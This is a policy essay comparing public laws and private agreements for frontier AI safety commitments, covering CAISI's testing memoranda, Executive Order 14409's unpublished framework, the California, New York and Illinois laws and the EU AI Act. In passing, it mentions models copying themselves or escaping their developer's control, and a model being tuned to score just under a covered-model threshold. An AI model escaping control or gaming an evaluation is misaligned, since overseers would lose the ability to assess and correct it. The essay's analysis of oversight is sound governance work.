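# Public Regulation or Private Agreements for Frontier AI Safety Commitments

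## What a safety commitment is and the forms it can take

A safety commitment is an AI developer's undertaking to test, report on, secure or restrict a frontier model, meaning a model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A law can impose the commitment, or the developer can make it voluntarily. The dangers these commitments address are fairly constant. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, compares twelve company policies, in which the most common dangers are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Governments would like to know about such abilities before a model reaches the public, but they disagree with each other and with the companies about what form the commitment should take.

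One safety commitment a developer can make is to let a government examine a model before release. A legislature could require this in a sentence such as "a large frontier developer shall give the agency access to each new frontier model at least 30 days before release". The sentence is invented, but its opening words follow California's Senate Bill 53 (S.B. 53), which requires large developers to publish a safety framework. A real statute would also define a large developer, name the agency and set a penalty, and a developer that met the definition could not opt out. Legislators do not yet usually address early access. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine American, European and voluntary frameworks in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found four recurring duties: to adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them.

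Signed public pledges usually replace "shall" with "commit" or "undertake" and add qualifiers. The companies that joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 agreed to give trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate", details that they could not publish. Sharing information about a model is a weaker commitment than giving access to it, and each company decides what is appropriate.

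When an agreement is unpublished, outsiders can judge it only by its announcement. In August 2024, the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Under the memoranda, government testers would receive "major new models" before and after public release. The notice omits which models count as major, how many days the testers get, and what happens if a company is late. The memoranda may settle these points in detail or not at all.

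Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lies somewhere between these forms. Under its full text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers "would be able to" give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order sets no minimum period, and the 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework containing the working terms. They finished it by 1 August, but the White House has not published it.

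### Two questions inside "public or private"

The phrase "public or private" conflates whether outsiders can read a commitment's text with whether its terms apply to every developer in scope or only to those that sign. These two distinctions are independent, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Terms for every developer in scope | Terms only for developers that sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Anyone can read the text** | A state statute: California's S.B. 53 | A published pledge: the Seoul commitments of 2024 |
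| **Outsiders cannot read the text** | A general framework: the White House testing framework of 2026 (though developers join by choice) | A company's own agreement with the US testing centre: the memoranda of 2024 with Anthropic and OpenAI |

The White House testing framework fits its cell imperfectly. Like a law, it has a single text for all developers whose models pass a classified threshold of cyber capability, but it does not bind developers who choose not to join. It is the nearest real case to a rule that is both secret and compulsory for a whole industry, which would be a strange kind of law because companies cannot comply with terms they have never seen. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a report on a little-known news site, draws on an index that the government produced in a lawsuit over the records. The report describes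 a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", which the government withheld in full. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal but not the page count.

The secrecy matters to developers as well as the public. Shortly before the White House briefed selected companies on the framework, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that uninvited firms could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in.

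Whether a commitment is voluntary is independent of whether it is secret. The Seoul commitments and the White House framework are both voluntary, but anyone can read the Seoul commitments and almost nobody can read the framework. Compulsory regimes can also have confidential parts, since CSIS notes that developers required to publish a safety framework may often redact it. Arguments about whether commitments should be compulsory are therefore separate from arguments about whether they should be public. A document's title doesn't determine whether it is public either. The American memoranda of 2024 are unpublished, but a government could publish a memorandum as easily as a statute.

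### The testing bodies and their powers

The American testing body is part of NIST and has had three names. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under an executive order from President Biden. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* lists "voluntary agreements" with developers among CAISI's tasks. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

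The centre could not compel a developer to hand over a model under any of these names. Executive Order 14409 did not change this. One clause rules out reading its section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The order also made the director of the National Security Agency, not CAISI, responsible for deciding which models pass the classified threshold, although CAISI has a part in the testing framework.

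CAISI is small for the job. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The November 2026 article also described a centre that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The move would not by itself give CAISI the power to compel, but some thought it might bring the centre more prominence and money, while critics feared political influence over the findings.

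The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, also works by agreement. At the 2023 Bletchley summit, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The institute could press them for access but had no legal power to require it. Some of its supporters oppose giving it regulatory powers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that such powers would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body.

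The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger powers than the other two bodies. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission, acting through the office, can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and fine a provider that refuses. It can use these powers to check compliance and investigate serious risks, but it does not routinely examine every model before release, so even this office lacks the 30-day rule in the invented statute above. In the United States, the power to compel frontier developers to act on safety lies mainly with the states, under laws such as S.B. 53.

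### From the pledges of 2023 to the first laws

The White House obtained the first of these commitments in July 2023, when several companies accepted the eight undertakings in the White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to:

- attack their own models in search of weaknesses ("red-teaming"), with outside experts taking part;
- work toward sharing information on risks with governments and each other;
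- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- reward outsiders who find flaws;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images;
- publish reports on what each major new model can and cannot do;
- give priority to research on bias, privacy and other societal risks;
- build systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The red-teaming was to cover biological, chemical and cyber risks, and models' capacity to copy themselves. None of the eight expressly promised a government access to an unreleased model.

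The companies meant the pledges to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. The text doesn't specify how to decide when that has happened, or whether a state law would be enough. The drafters still saw the pledges as a stopgap, and in the same document they described them as a first step toward binding obligations.

A second version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), followed in September 2023. The July commitments on particular models had covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September version instead used each company's own best model as the baseline, so it would have covered a much improved model from a company well behind the leaders, even if the July version did not. It also tied red-teaming to privacy law and contractual obligations. Outsiders can find these changes by comparing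 the two documents, but they cannot do the same for CAISI's agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the May 2026 notice of agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, mentions that CAISI and its earlier partners had renegotiated their terms, but not which terms changed.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were stricter on paper. Sixteen companies from several countries signed at first, including Zhipu.ai of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, and four more joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an unofficial copy of the text as of that September, held in a database of AI governance documents. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable without safeguards,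 and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds.

The companies kept considerable discretion. Each set its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and could change its approach later if it published the reasons. It could also withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. The text mentions government testing only as one source of results that a company should consider. The published American and Korean texts were vague about early access, and the first explicit American promise of it came three months later, in the two unpublished memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI.

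The EU had meanwhile enacted its AI Act in June 2024. In the United States, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, a frontier AI bill, in September 2024 and signed the less strict S.B. 53 a year later. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Illinois approved its own bill in 2026. CSIS observes that the bills that became law were the modest ones, close to what companies already did. S.B. 53, for example, legally requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which companies had voluntarily agreed to do at Seoul.

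Congress has passed no equivalent. On 1 December 2026, a month after Democrats won both chambers, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was still unclear what form federal action on AI would take. The newest form of commitment at federal level was again a published pledge, the Accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported the first implementation dates in December.

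### Four tests for comparing the forms

Commitments differ in what is disclosed and to whom. The terms, the names of the participating companies and any test results can each be public or confidential. Under the White House framework, all three can stay confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that neither the administration nor the companies had to release results or say whether they had participated. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to say that his company had submitted its Astra model. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists facts that a company could share with either the public or trusted partners before a training run, such as the expected dates, the computing power, a description of the data and the expected capability level.

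Cross-referencing means that one law, agreement or policy cites, adopts or relies on the terms of another. The 2023 pledges did this in a small way by naming NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as an example of a shared standard. A legislature could go further and make an existing pledge compulsory, or one government could accept tests done under another's agreement. A commitment supports cross-referencing if people who were not party to it can build on it and know what they are relying on.

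Consent is the agreement that a party must give before a term can bind it, be changed or be made public. The forms of commitment differ at each of these stages. A legislature can bind a developer, and later amend the law, without the developer's consent. A Seoul signatory joined voluntarily and can revise its own approach. In an agreement between a company and an agency, each side would ordinarily need the other's consent to change a term, and perhaps to publish it, while the people whom a dangerous model might harm have no say.

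Accountability requires that someone other than the developer can find out whether it kept the commitment, and that the developer faces consequences if it didn't. The Seoul signatories used the word more narrowly, to mean internal governance with assigned roles and resources. A company can have that in place without outsiders learning anything. Consequences other than fines also count. A journalist who catches a company breaking a published pledge can damage its reputation, but a company that misses a date in an unpublished agreement may lose only the goodwill of the officials who know about it.

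## The case for private agreements, and how they work

American testers also rely on developers' goodwill for access to unreleased models. No federal law requires developers to give CAISI their models, yet NIST reported in May 2026 that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements, including some of leading unreleased models. The notice gives no breakdown by company or date, so outsiders cannot tell how many evaluations came early enough to affect a release. Defenders of private agreements can still point to a testing system that works without a law requiring developers to take part.

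### How CAISI tests a model by agreement

Each of the August 2024 memoranda covers a single company. The government's testers were to receive models from OpenAI and Anthropic and work with the companies on how to measure a model's abilities and dangers, and how to reduce the dangers. The testers also planned to suggest safety improvements, in collaboration with UK AISI. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* described the agreements as going deeper than earlier voluntary pledges because they let officials review the models.

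Some public evidence that the arrangement helps dates from September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), CAISI and UK AISI found security issues in both companies' systems, and the companies published blog posts about the improvements they made as a result. NIST has an interest in praising its own centre, but the companies described the fixes themselves.

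In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to voluntary testing before release. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, in Tom's Hardware, pointed out that every major American frontier lab was now taking part. CAISI had also renegotiated its terms with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration had published in July 2025.

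In NIST's short description of the testing, the developer supplies the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. A released model may refuse to help with a cyberattack, and testers learn little from the refusal about what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards or stole the weights. Specialists from other parts of government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, presumably for test questions that draw on secret knowledge of weapons or intrusion methods. The testers then share their findings, and the developer decides what to change. NIST calls the outcome "voluntary product improvements" and does not mention any power to delay a release.

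The legal form of the agreements is only partly public. NIST called the 2024 agreements memoranda of understanding (MOUs), which record what two parties intend to do, usually without creating duties that a court would enforce. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI now "reflect updated MOUs". For Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, NIST used only the word "agreements". Doolpa (2026), a minor website, calls these memoranda too, which is plausible, but NIST's announcement does not confirm it.

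In March 2026 CAISI used a different instrument, a CRADA, which is a type of research and development agreement that federal law provides for joint work between government laboratories and outside partners. It signed the agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for computing on data without handing the data over. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) names the instrument in its title, so the agency can evidently disclose the type of agreement when it wants to. A research agreement can settle who owns an invention or who may use the data, while a memorandum may record little more than an intention to cooperate.

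The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, found that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier developer. CAISI has extended coverage by signing up three more companies, but its announcement of the new agreements contains no promise to publish results.

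### Executive Order 14409 and the August framework

CAISI's agreements cover national security risks in general, while Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities. In April 2026, two months before the order, Anthropic announced that it would give its Mythos model to selected partners before wider release so that they could strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* includes the announcement as background to the order. The order adds a government stage to the same sequence.

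The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set this up, and required them to consult NIST, among other bodies. They first had to develop a classified benchmarking process to test models' cyber abilities, and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. They also have to "maintain" the process. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), takes this to mean that the tests will change as frontier models advance, and contrasts them with the EU AI Act's public criteria for sorting systems by risk.

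Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer might therefore learn how its own model scored, but it has no guarantee of knowing the threshold beforehand. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), another law firm's analysis, warned clients about this and added that the public would not be able to comment on the criteria, although it usually can when federal agencies set standards.

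The second task was to design the voluntary framework, through which a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

A developer that plans to give a covered model to its partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 April could give the government access on 30 January, about two months before the public release. It could also offer three days' access and still be within "up to 30 days". The order does not explain how to count the days for a developer that releases straight to the public. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* reports that an unsigned draft had set the review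 period at 90 days, so the government cut the period by two-thirds before the framework existed.

The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but leaves the terms to the framework. Insider risk would include an official who leaks or steals a model. Limits on use would presumably stop an agency that received a model for testing from using it for anything else. Ropes & Gray advised developers to scrutinise the terms before opting in.

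Section 3 of the order ends with the bar on mandatory licensing, preclearance and permits. Under a later, less widely reported clause, the order creates no new right that anyone could enforce in court against the United States or its officials. A developer whose secrets leaked from a government computer would therefore have to rely on other laws or on whatever commitments the framework contains.

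Outsiders know of the framework's contents mainly from people who have read it or attended meetings about it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* quoted a White House official as saying that the administration would not necessarily share a document widely just because it was unclassified. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* then cited three sources who said that only participating companies would receive the details. It also reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

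Semafor reported that the framework was expected to mirror the evaluations already under way. If it does, CAISI's partners may already have accepted most of it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, partly relaying Politico, reports that the White House accepted the developers' request to continue A/B testing, in which a company compares versions of a product, without government interference. Depending on the wording, some users might get a version of a model before officials have finished examining it. The article also reports that the framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This would be a large gap, because a company can withdraw a closed model if a danger turns up after release but cannot recall weights that people have already copied. Both points are second-hand, and only the framework's text could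 show whether they are correct, which is one reason for the lawsuit over its release.

### Access for the UK AI Security Institute

British testers also depend on developers' agreement, and the detailed arrangements that followed the 2023 Bletchley undertaking are unpublished. UK AISI does some of its work with the American centre. FedScoop reported in 2024 that the two institutes had their own memorandum to create a common approach to testing. Their joint work led to the 2025 security fixes.

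NIST's announcements of this joint work omit the terms that matter most for judging British access: whether UK AISI receives a model directly from the developer or works through CAISI, how many days it has, whether it gets versions without safeguards, and whether a company can stop it from publishing a finding. The memorandum between the two institutes cannot settle these terms, because the two governments cannot give each other access to a company's model without the company's agreement.

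If Washington uses the White House framework to decide which foreign bodies count as trusted partners, British access to some American models might come to depend partly on a text that neither Parliament nor the British public can read. Axios asked the British government about the framework several times and received no response.

### Access without a law

A testing arrangement involves at least three kinds of information: the test content (questions, methods and scoring), the results (what the testers found), and the terms (rules such as when the developer supplies a model, in what version, and who may see it). Supporters of private agreements often discuss confidentiality without distinguishing among these, but a good reason to keep one secret may not apply to the others.

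The Trump administration defends its approach mainly as an alternative to regulation. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry to balance innovation and security" (New York Times, quoted by IAPP). Congress has passed no mandatory rule, so an agreement that a company will sign gives the government more than it would otherwise have.

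Developers have welcomed the arrangement too. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* reported that when OpenAI signed in 2024, Sam Altman wrote, "we think it's important that this happens at the national level". S.B. 1047 was then on its way to Governor Newsom. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* read the remark as a dig at the bill, and noted that breaking the state law would have brought penalties, unlike breaking a voluntary memorandum. Altman may have meant only that testing weapons-related abilities is a federal job. But a company can value an agreement partly because it weakens the case for a law, and in that case the absence of a law is a poor argument for the agreement.

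The argument from access supports voluntary agreements, whose terms can be public. It supports secret terms only if developers would refuse to sign agreements that the public could read. There is weak evidence that they would, since the first explicit American promises of early access came in the unpublished memoranda, perhaps because companies concede more in private. But the testing centre was also new, and officials may not have asked for as much before it existed.

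The Congressional Research Service raises a different problem with any voluntary scheme. If a major developer declines to take part, the government has no visibility into its models, however good the terms are for other developers.

### Candour about weaknesses

A company that expects its test results to appear in the press has a reason to show the testers less. That reason is strongest for the tests CAISI most needs, in which the model runs without safeguards and produces its most alarming answers. A published transcript could embarrass the company, help a competitor or turn up in a lawsuit. Under a private agreement, the company can treat the testers as outside experts whose job is to help it. In May 2026, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that CAISI's technical, scientific and national security expertise complements Microsoft's own testing, according to News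 Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. NIST similarly lists "information-sharing" among the things the agreements support.

The security fixes of 2025 fit this argument well. CAISI and UK AISI found flaws, OpenAI and Anthropic fixed them, and the public learned about them afterwards. If the testers had announced the flaws immediately, attackers could have used them before they were fixed. Because the companies chose to publish, we can't tell from this one case whether they would have been less forthcoming under a rule requiring publication after a fixed delay. The case supports keeping results secret until a company has fixed the problem, but it offers less support for permanent secrecy.

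CAISI has also published an evaluation of a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that is not among its five announced partners. The centre loses little by publishing, because it does not need DeepSeek's cooperation. It risks more when it publishes about a partner, which can stop supplying unreleased models. The public gets a frank report on a foreign competitor but very little about the American models that more Americans use. Defenders can fairly reply that the centre would not see the partners' unreleased models at all without accepting this limitation.

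Publishing an agreement's terms would not obviously make developers less candid. A clause that requires a developer to supply a version without safeguards reveals no flaw in any model, and NIST has already said publicly that developers frequently supply such versions. Publishing some terms might even make companies more candid. A developer will speak more freely when it knows exactly which officials can see a result, and that matters more since the Associated Press reported that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to the White House.

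### Trade secrets and attackers

Developers who submit a model to the government take a commercial risk. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies in the White House framework may face probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and their own red-teaming results. Competitors would pay a great deal for the answers, and a thief who obtained the weights could run the model without its safeguards. The Congressional Research Service also notes that collecting such details in federal systems could make those systems a target. Protecting this material is a strong reason for secrecy, and few critics of the agreements dispute it.

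Technology may reduce the amount of material that developers and the government have to share with each other. CAISI and OpenMined are working on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping the model, the data or the test confidential. Roughly, an evaluator could send a test to run on the developer's own computers and get back only the scores that both sides had agreed to share. The government would then hold less material worth stealing. The project is still at the research stage, and tests that need many rounds of open-ended probing may be hard to run this way.

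Secrecy also keeps the tests from attackers. A detailed benchmark for offensive hacking lists tasks that an expert considers difficult and useful, and Campus Technology accepts that publishing one could give malicious actors a "roadmap" for evaluating or improving their systems. Publication would also spoil the test, because a developer could train a model on the questions, or adjust it to score just under the threshold and so avoid being covered. These points justify secrecy for the benchmark and probably for the exact threshold. They also apply to some results, because an attacker who read that a named model can break into a certain kind of control system would know which model to steal.

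They apply to very few of the terms. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that the government has 30 days to examine a model, and the White House has published that figure. Some practical details deserve protection, such as the building where the tests take place or the dates when an unprotected copy of a model will be there, but a general duty to store weights securely and delete them afterwards doesn't need to be secret. Developers would benefit from seeing that duty in writing before they decide to take part, because they bear the loss if the government's security fails.

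*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes a similar division. Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. She would keep the benchmark classified and leave the final decision with cleared agencies, but have NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. She would also add assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. Liu concedes that an extra assessor would take time and resources, which could matter a good deal in a review of at most 30 days. Publishing the partner criteria would not use any of that time.

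### Speed, and whether the terms could be public

NIST says it drafted the 2026 agreements with "the flexibility required to rapidly respond to continued AI advancements". Two parties can change an agreement as soon as both are willing. If a model unexpectedly proved good at designing toxins, CAISI and the developer could add new tests that week. A federal agency normally has to propose a change to a regulation, invite comments and answer them, which takes months at best. Legislatures can be slower still. A year passed between the veto of S.B. 1047 and the signing of S.B. 53.

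The record does not show how quickly the agreements change. The AI Action Plan came out in July 2025, and NIST announced terms renegotiated to reflect it about ten months later, although the parties may have settled them well before then. A developer can also refuse an amendment, which leaves the agreement unchanged. Within these limits, the argument for flexibility is sound. Tests designed for 2024 models would be of limited use on 2026 models, and an agency that had to consult the public on every new test would fall behind.

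This speed comes from the small number of parties who have to agree, not from secrecy. CAISI could amend its standard terms and publish them on its website the same day. Campus Technology reports that in August 2026 five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, called for a public framework and for an unclassified answer to their questions, with a classified annex if necessary. Standard terms could be divided in the same way. The public part would cover the length of access, the versions of the model, the agencies that may see it and the consequences of a missed date, while the annex would cover the tests and the security arrangements.

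Private terms give CAISI more room to bargain, which is a better answer to this than the official's remark about not broadcasting things. If the terms were public, developers would demand every concession that CAISI made to one of their competitors. Suppose one company will hand over a model six weeks early but won't share its training methods, while another will discuss its methods but offers only two weeks. CAISI can accept both offers in private, but if the terms were public, it might have to settle for two weeks and no training methods from everyone. Published terms could also make the companies' lawyers more cautious. Ropes & Gray notes that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become standards of care, the level of caution that courts and others come to expect. A developer that foresaw this might promise less in a public document than in a private one.

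The reply has some force for CAISI's agreements, which the centre negotiates company by company, but CAISI could still publish a common minimum and keep each company's additions private. The reply is much weaker for the White House framework, which is one text for every developer that joins and so has no individual concessions to hide. Secrecy also doesn't prevent voluntary terms from becoming requirements in practice. Campus Technology warns that the framework could become a de facto industry standard if federal contracts or funding came to depend on it. Companies outside the process would then face a standard they could not read. How much CAISI gains by negotiating in private depends on how much its five agreements differ, which NIST has not disclosed.

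## The case for published, binding rules, and how they work

California's S.B. 53 sets the same public terms for every developer it covers, so there are no separate deals to disclose. According to the legislature's opening findings, in the unofficial copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the major developers already routinely published safety frameworks, but "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". Legislators wanted timely and accurate information from all of them, so they made publication compulsory.

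New York and Illinois then reused much of the text. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, all three state laws follow the same template. The EU's AI Act is older, covers more models, and gives its enforcer much stronger powers.

### What the laws require

The three state laws apply to a developer that trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

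The laws deal only with catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident would have to involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The laws don't cover, for example, a chatbot that defames someone.

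A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including how it sets danger thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages models that only its own staff use. The laws let the developer decide on its own thresholds and safeguards, but require it to follow the approach it publishes. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

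The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU to document it. If a model carries "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to DLA Piper (2025), the EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. CSIS notes that the EU can also designate smaller models, and that its list of risks extends to large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

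| | Who is covered | What the developer must publish | What goes to the authority | Maximum penalty | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California S.B. 53** (in force) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework; transparency report for each new model | Critical incidents within 15 days; regular summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
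| **New York RAISE Act** (from 1 January 2027) | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same, with the framework described "in detail" | Critical incidents within 72 hours; summaries of risks from internal use; a statement of identity and ownership | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing statement | Attorney general; a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
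| **Illinois S.B. 315** (duties as the state senate passed them) | The same thresholds | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of an annual audit from 2028 | Critical incidents within 72 hours; summaries of risks from internal use; a disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general |
| **EU AI Act** | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties for systemic risk | Summary of the content used for training | Notice that a model has crossed the threshold; technical documents on request; serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, through the AI Office |

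Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* is the source for the Illinois penalties. In California and New York, the main penalty clauses cover only large developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must still publish a basic transparency report, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but those clauses set no fine for failing to do so.

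The fines differ greatly in size. A million-dollar fine is 0.2% of the revenue at which an American developer counts as large, while a provider with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million under the AI Act. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate models. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a provider that ignores the request. None of these American state laws gives an attorney general a comparable power.

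New York's closest equivalent to a licence is a filing requirement. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the new office's costs. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed but does not judge whether their models are safe.

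None of the four laws requires developers to give the government every new model before release, which is the main thing CAISI's agreements provide. The state laws, which at present deal with plans, reports and incidents, leave room for those agreements. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* does not count giving a model to a third party mainly for research, development or evaluation as "deploying" it, and the other two states have a similar exclusion. A developer can therefore give CAISI a model in March and publish its transparency report in May, when it releases the model to customers.

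### How a broken promise becomes a violation

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue publishes a framework under S.B. 53 promising that outside biologists will test each new model for two weeks before release. A competitor then launches early, and the developer releases its own model without the test.

S.B. 53 requires the developer to describe how it uses third parties, but it does not require outside biologists. The developer chose to promise a two-week test. Because a large developer must also "comply with" the framework it has published, the developer broke state law as well as its own policy when it skipped the test.

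When it releases the model, the developer must also publish a transparency report summarising how far outside evaluators were involved and what other steps it took under its framework. An honest report would reveal the missing test, and the developer would probably commit a second violation by publishing a false one, because the law bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

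The attorney general could learn of the breach from the report or from an employee. Staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents may report a violation to the attorney general, and the developer may not retaliate against them or use a contract to silence them. This kind of breach is fairly easy to prove without examining the model, because an investigator would need only the published framework, the release date and evidence that nobody had carried out the test.

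The attorney general could then sue. The clause, as codified in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can bring the case, so a competitor that did carry out its tests cannot sue under the clause. The clause also doesn't explain how to count violations, and it doesn't let the attorney general stop the release. A company that expected to earn $10 million from launching two weeks early might decide the fine was worth paying.

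A better-advised developer would change its framework before releasing the model. S.B. 53 lets a company weaken a promise as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, the law would allow a developer to drop the test on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish the change on 31 March. A court might not accept a change made to avoid the test. Still, outsiders would eventually see both versions and the company's justification, whereas they cannot see these when CAISI and a developer amend a private memorandum.

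### The argument from the publicity of law

The philosophical case for published rules usually starts with the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he imagined a king called Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. In one, Rex writes a code but keeps it secret, so his subjects cannot tell how he will judge their disputes. Fuller concluded that a ruler who never publishes the rules has not made law.

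Fuller accepted that most people never read statutes, but he gave three reasons for publishing them anyway. The few who do read them influence how others behave. People can criticise a law only if they know what is in it. And if the rules are secret, outsiders cannot check whether officials are following them.

The American state laws illustrate the second of these. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, called California's bill "untethered to measurable standards" in a statement to the news service Stateline, published in Kiowa County Press' *California, New York could become first states to enact laws*. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the first RAISE text imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026),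 amendments signed in March 2026 addressed her concerns by bringing the law closer to California's. Both critics could make these complaints because they could read the text. If a clause in the White House testing framework were equally vague, only the group that has received the framework could criticize it.

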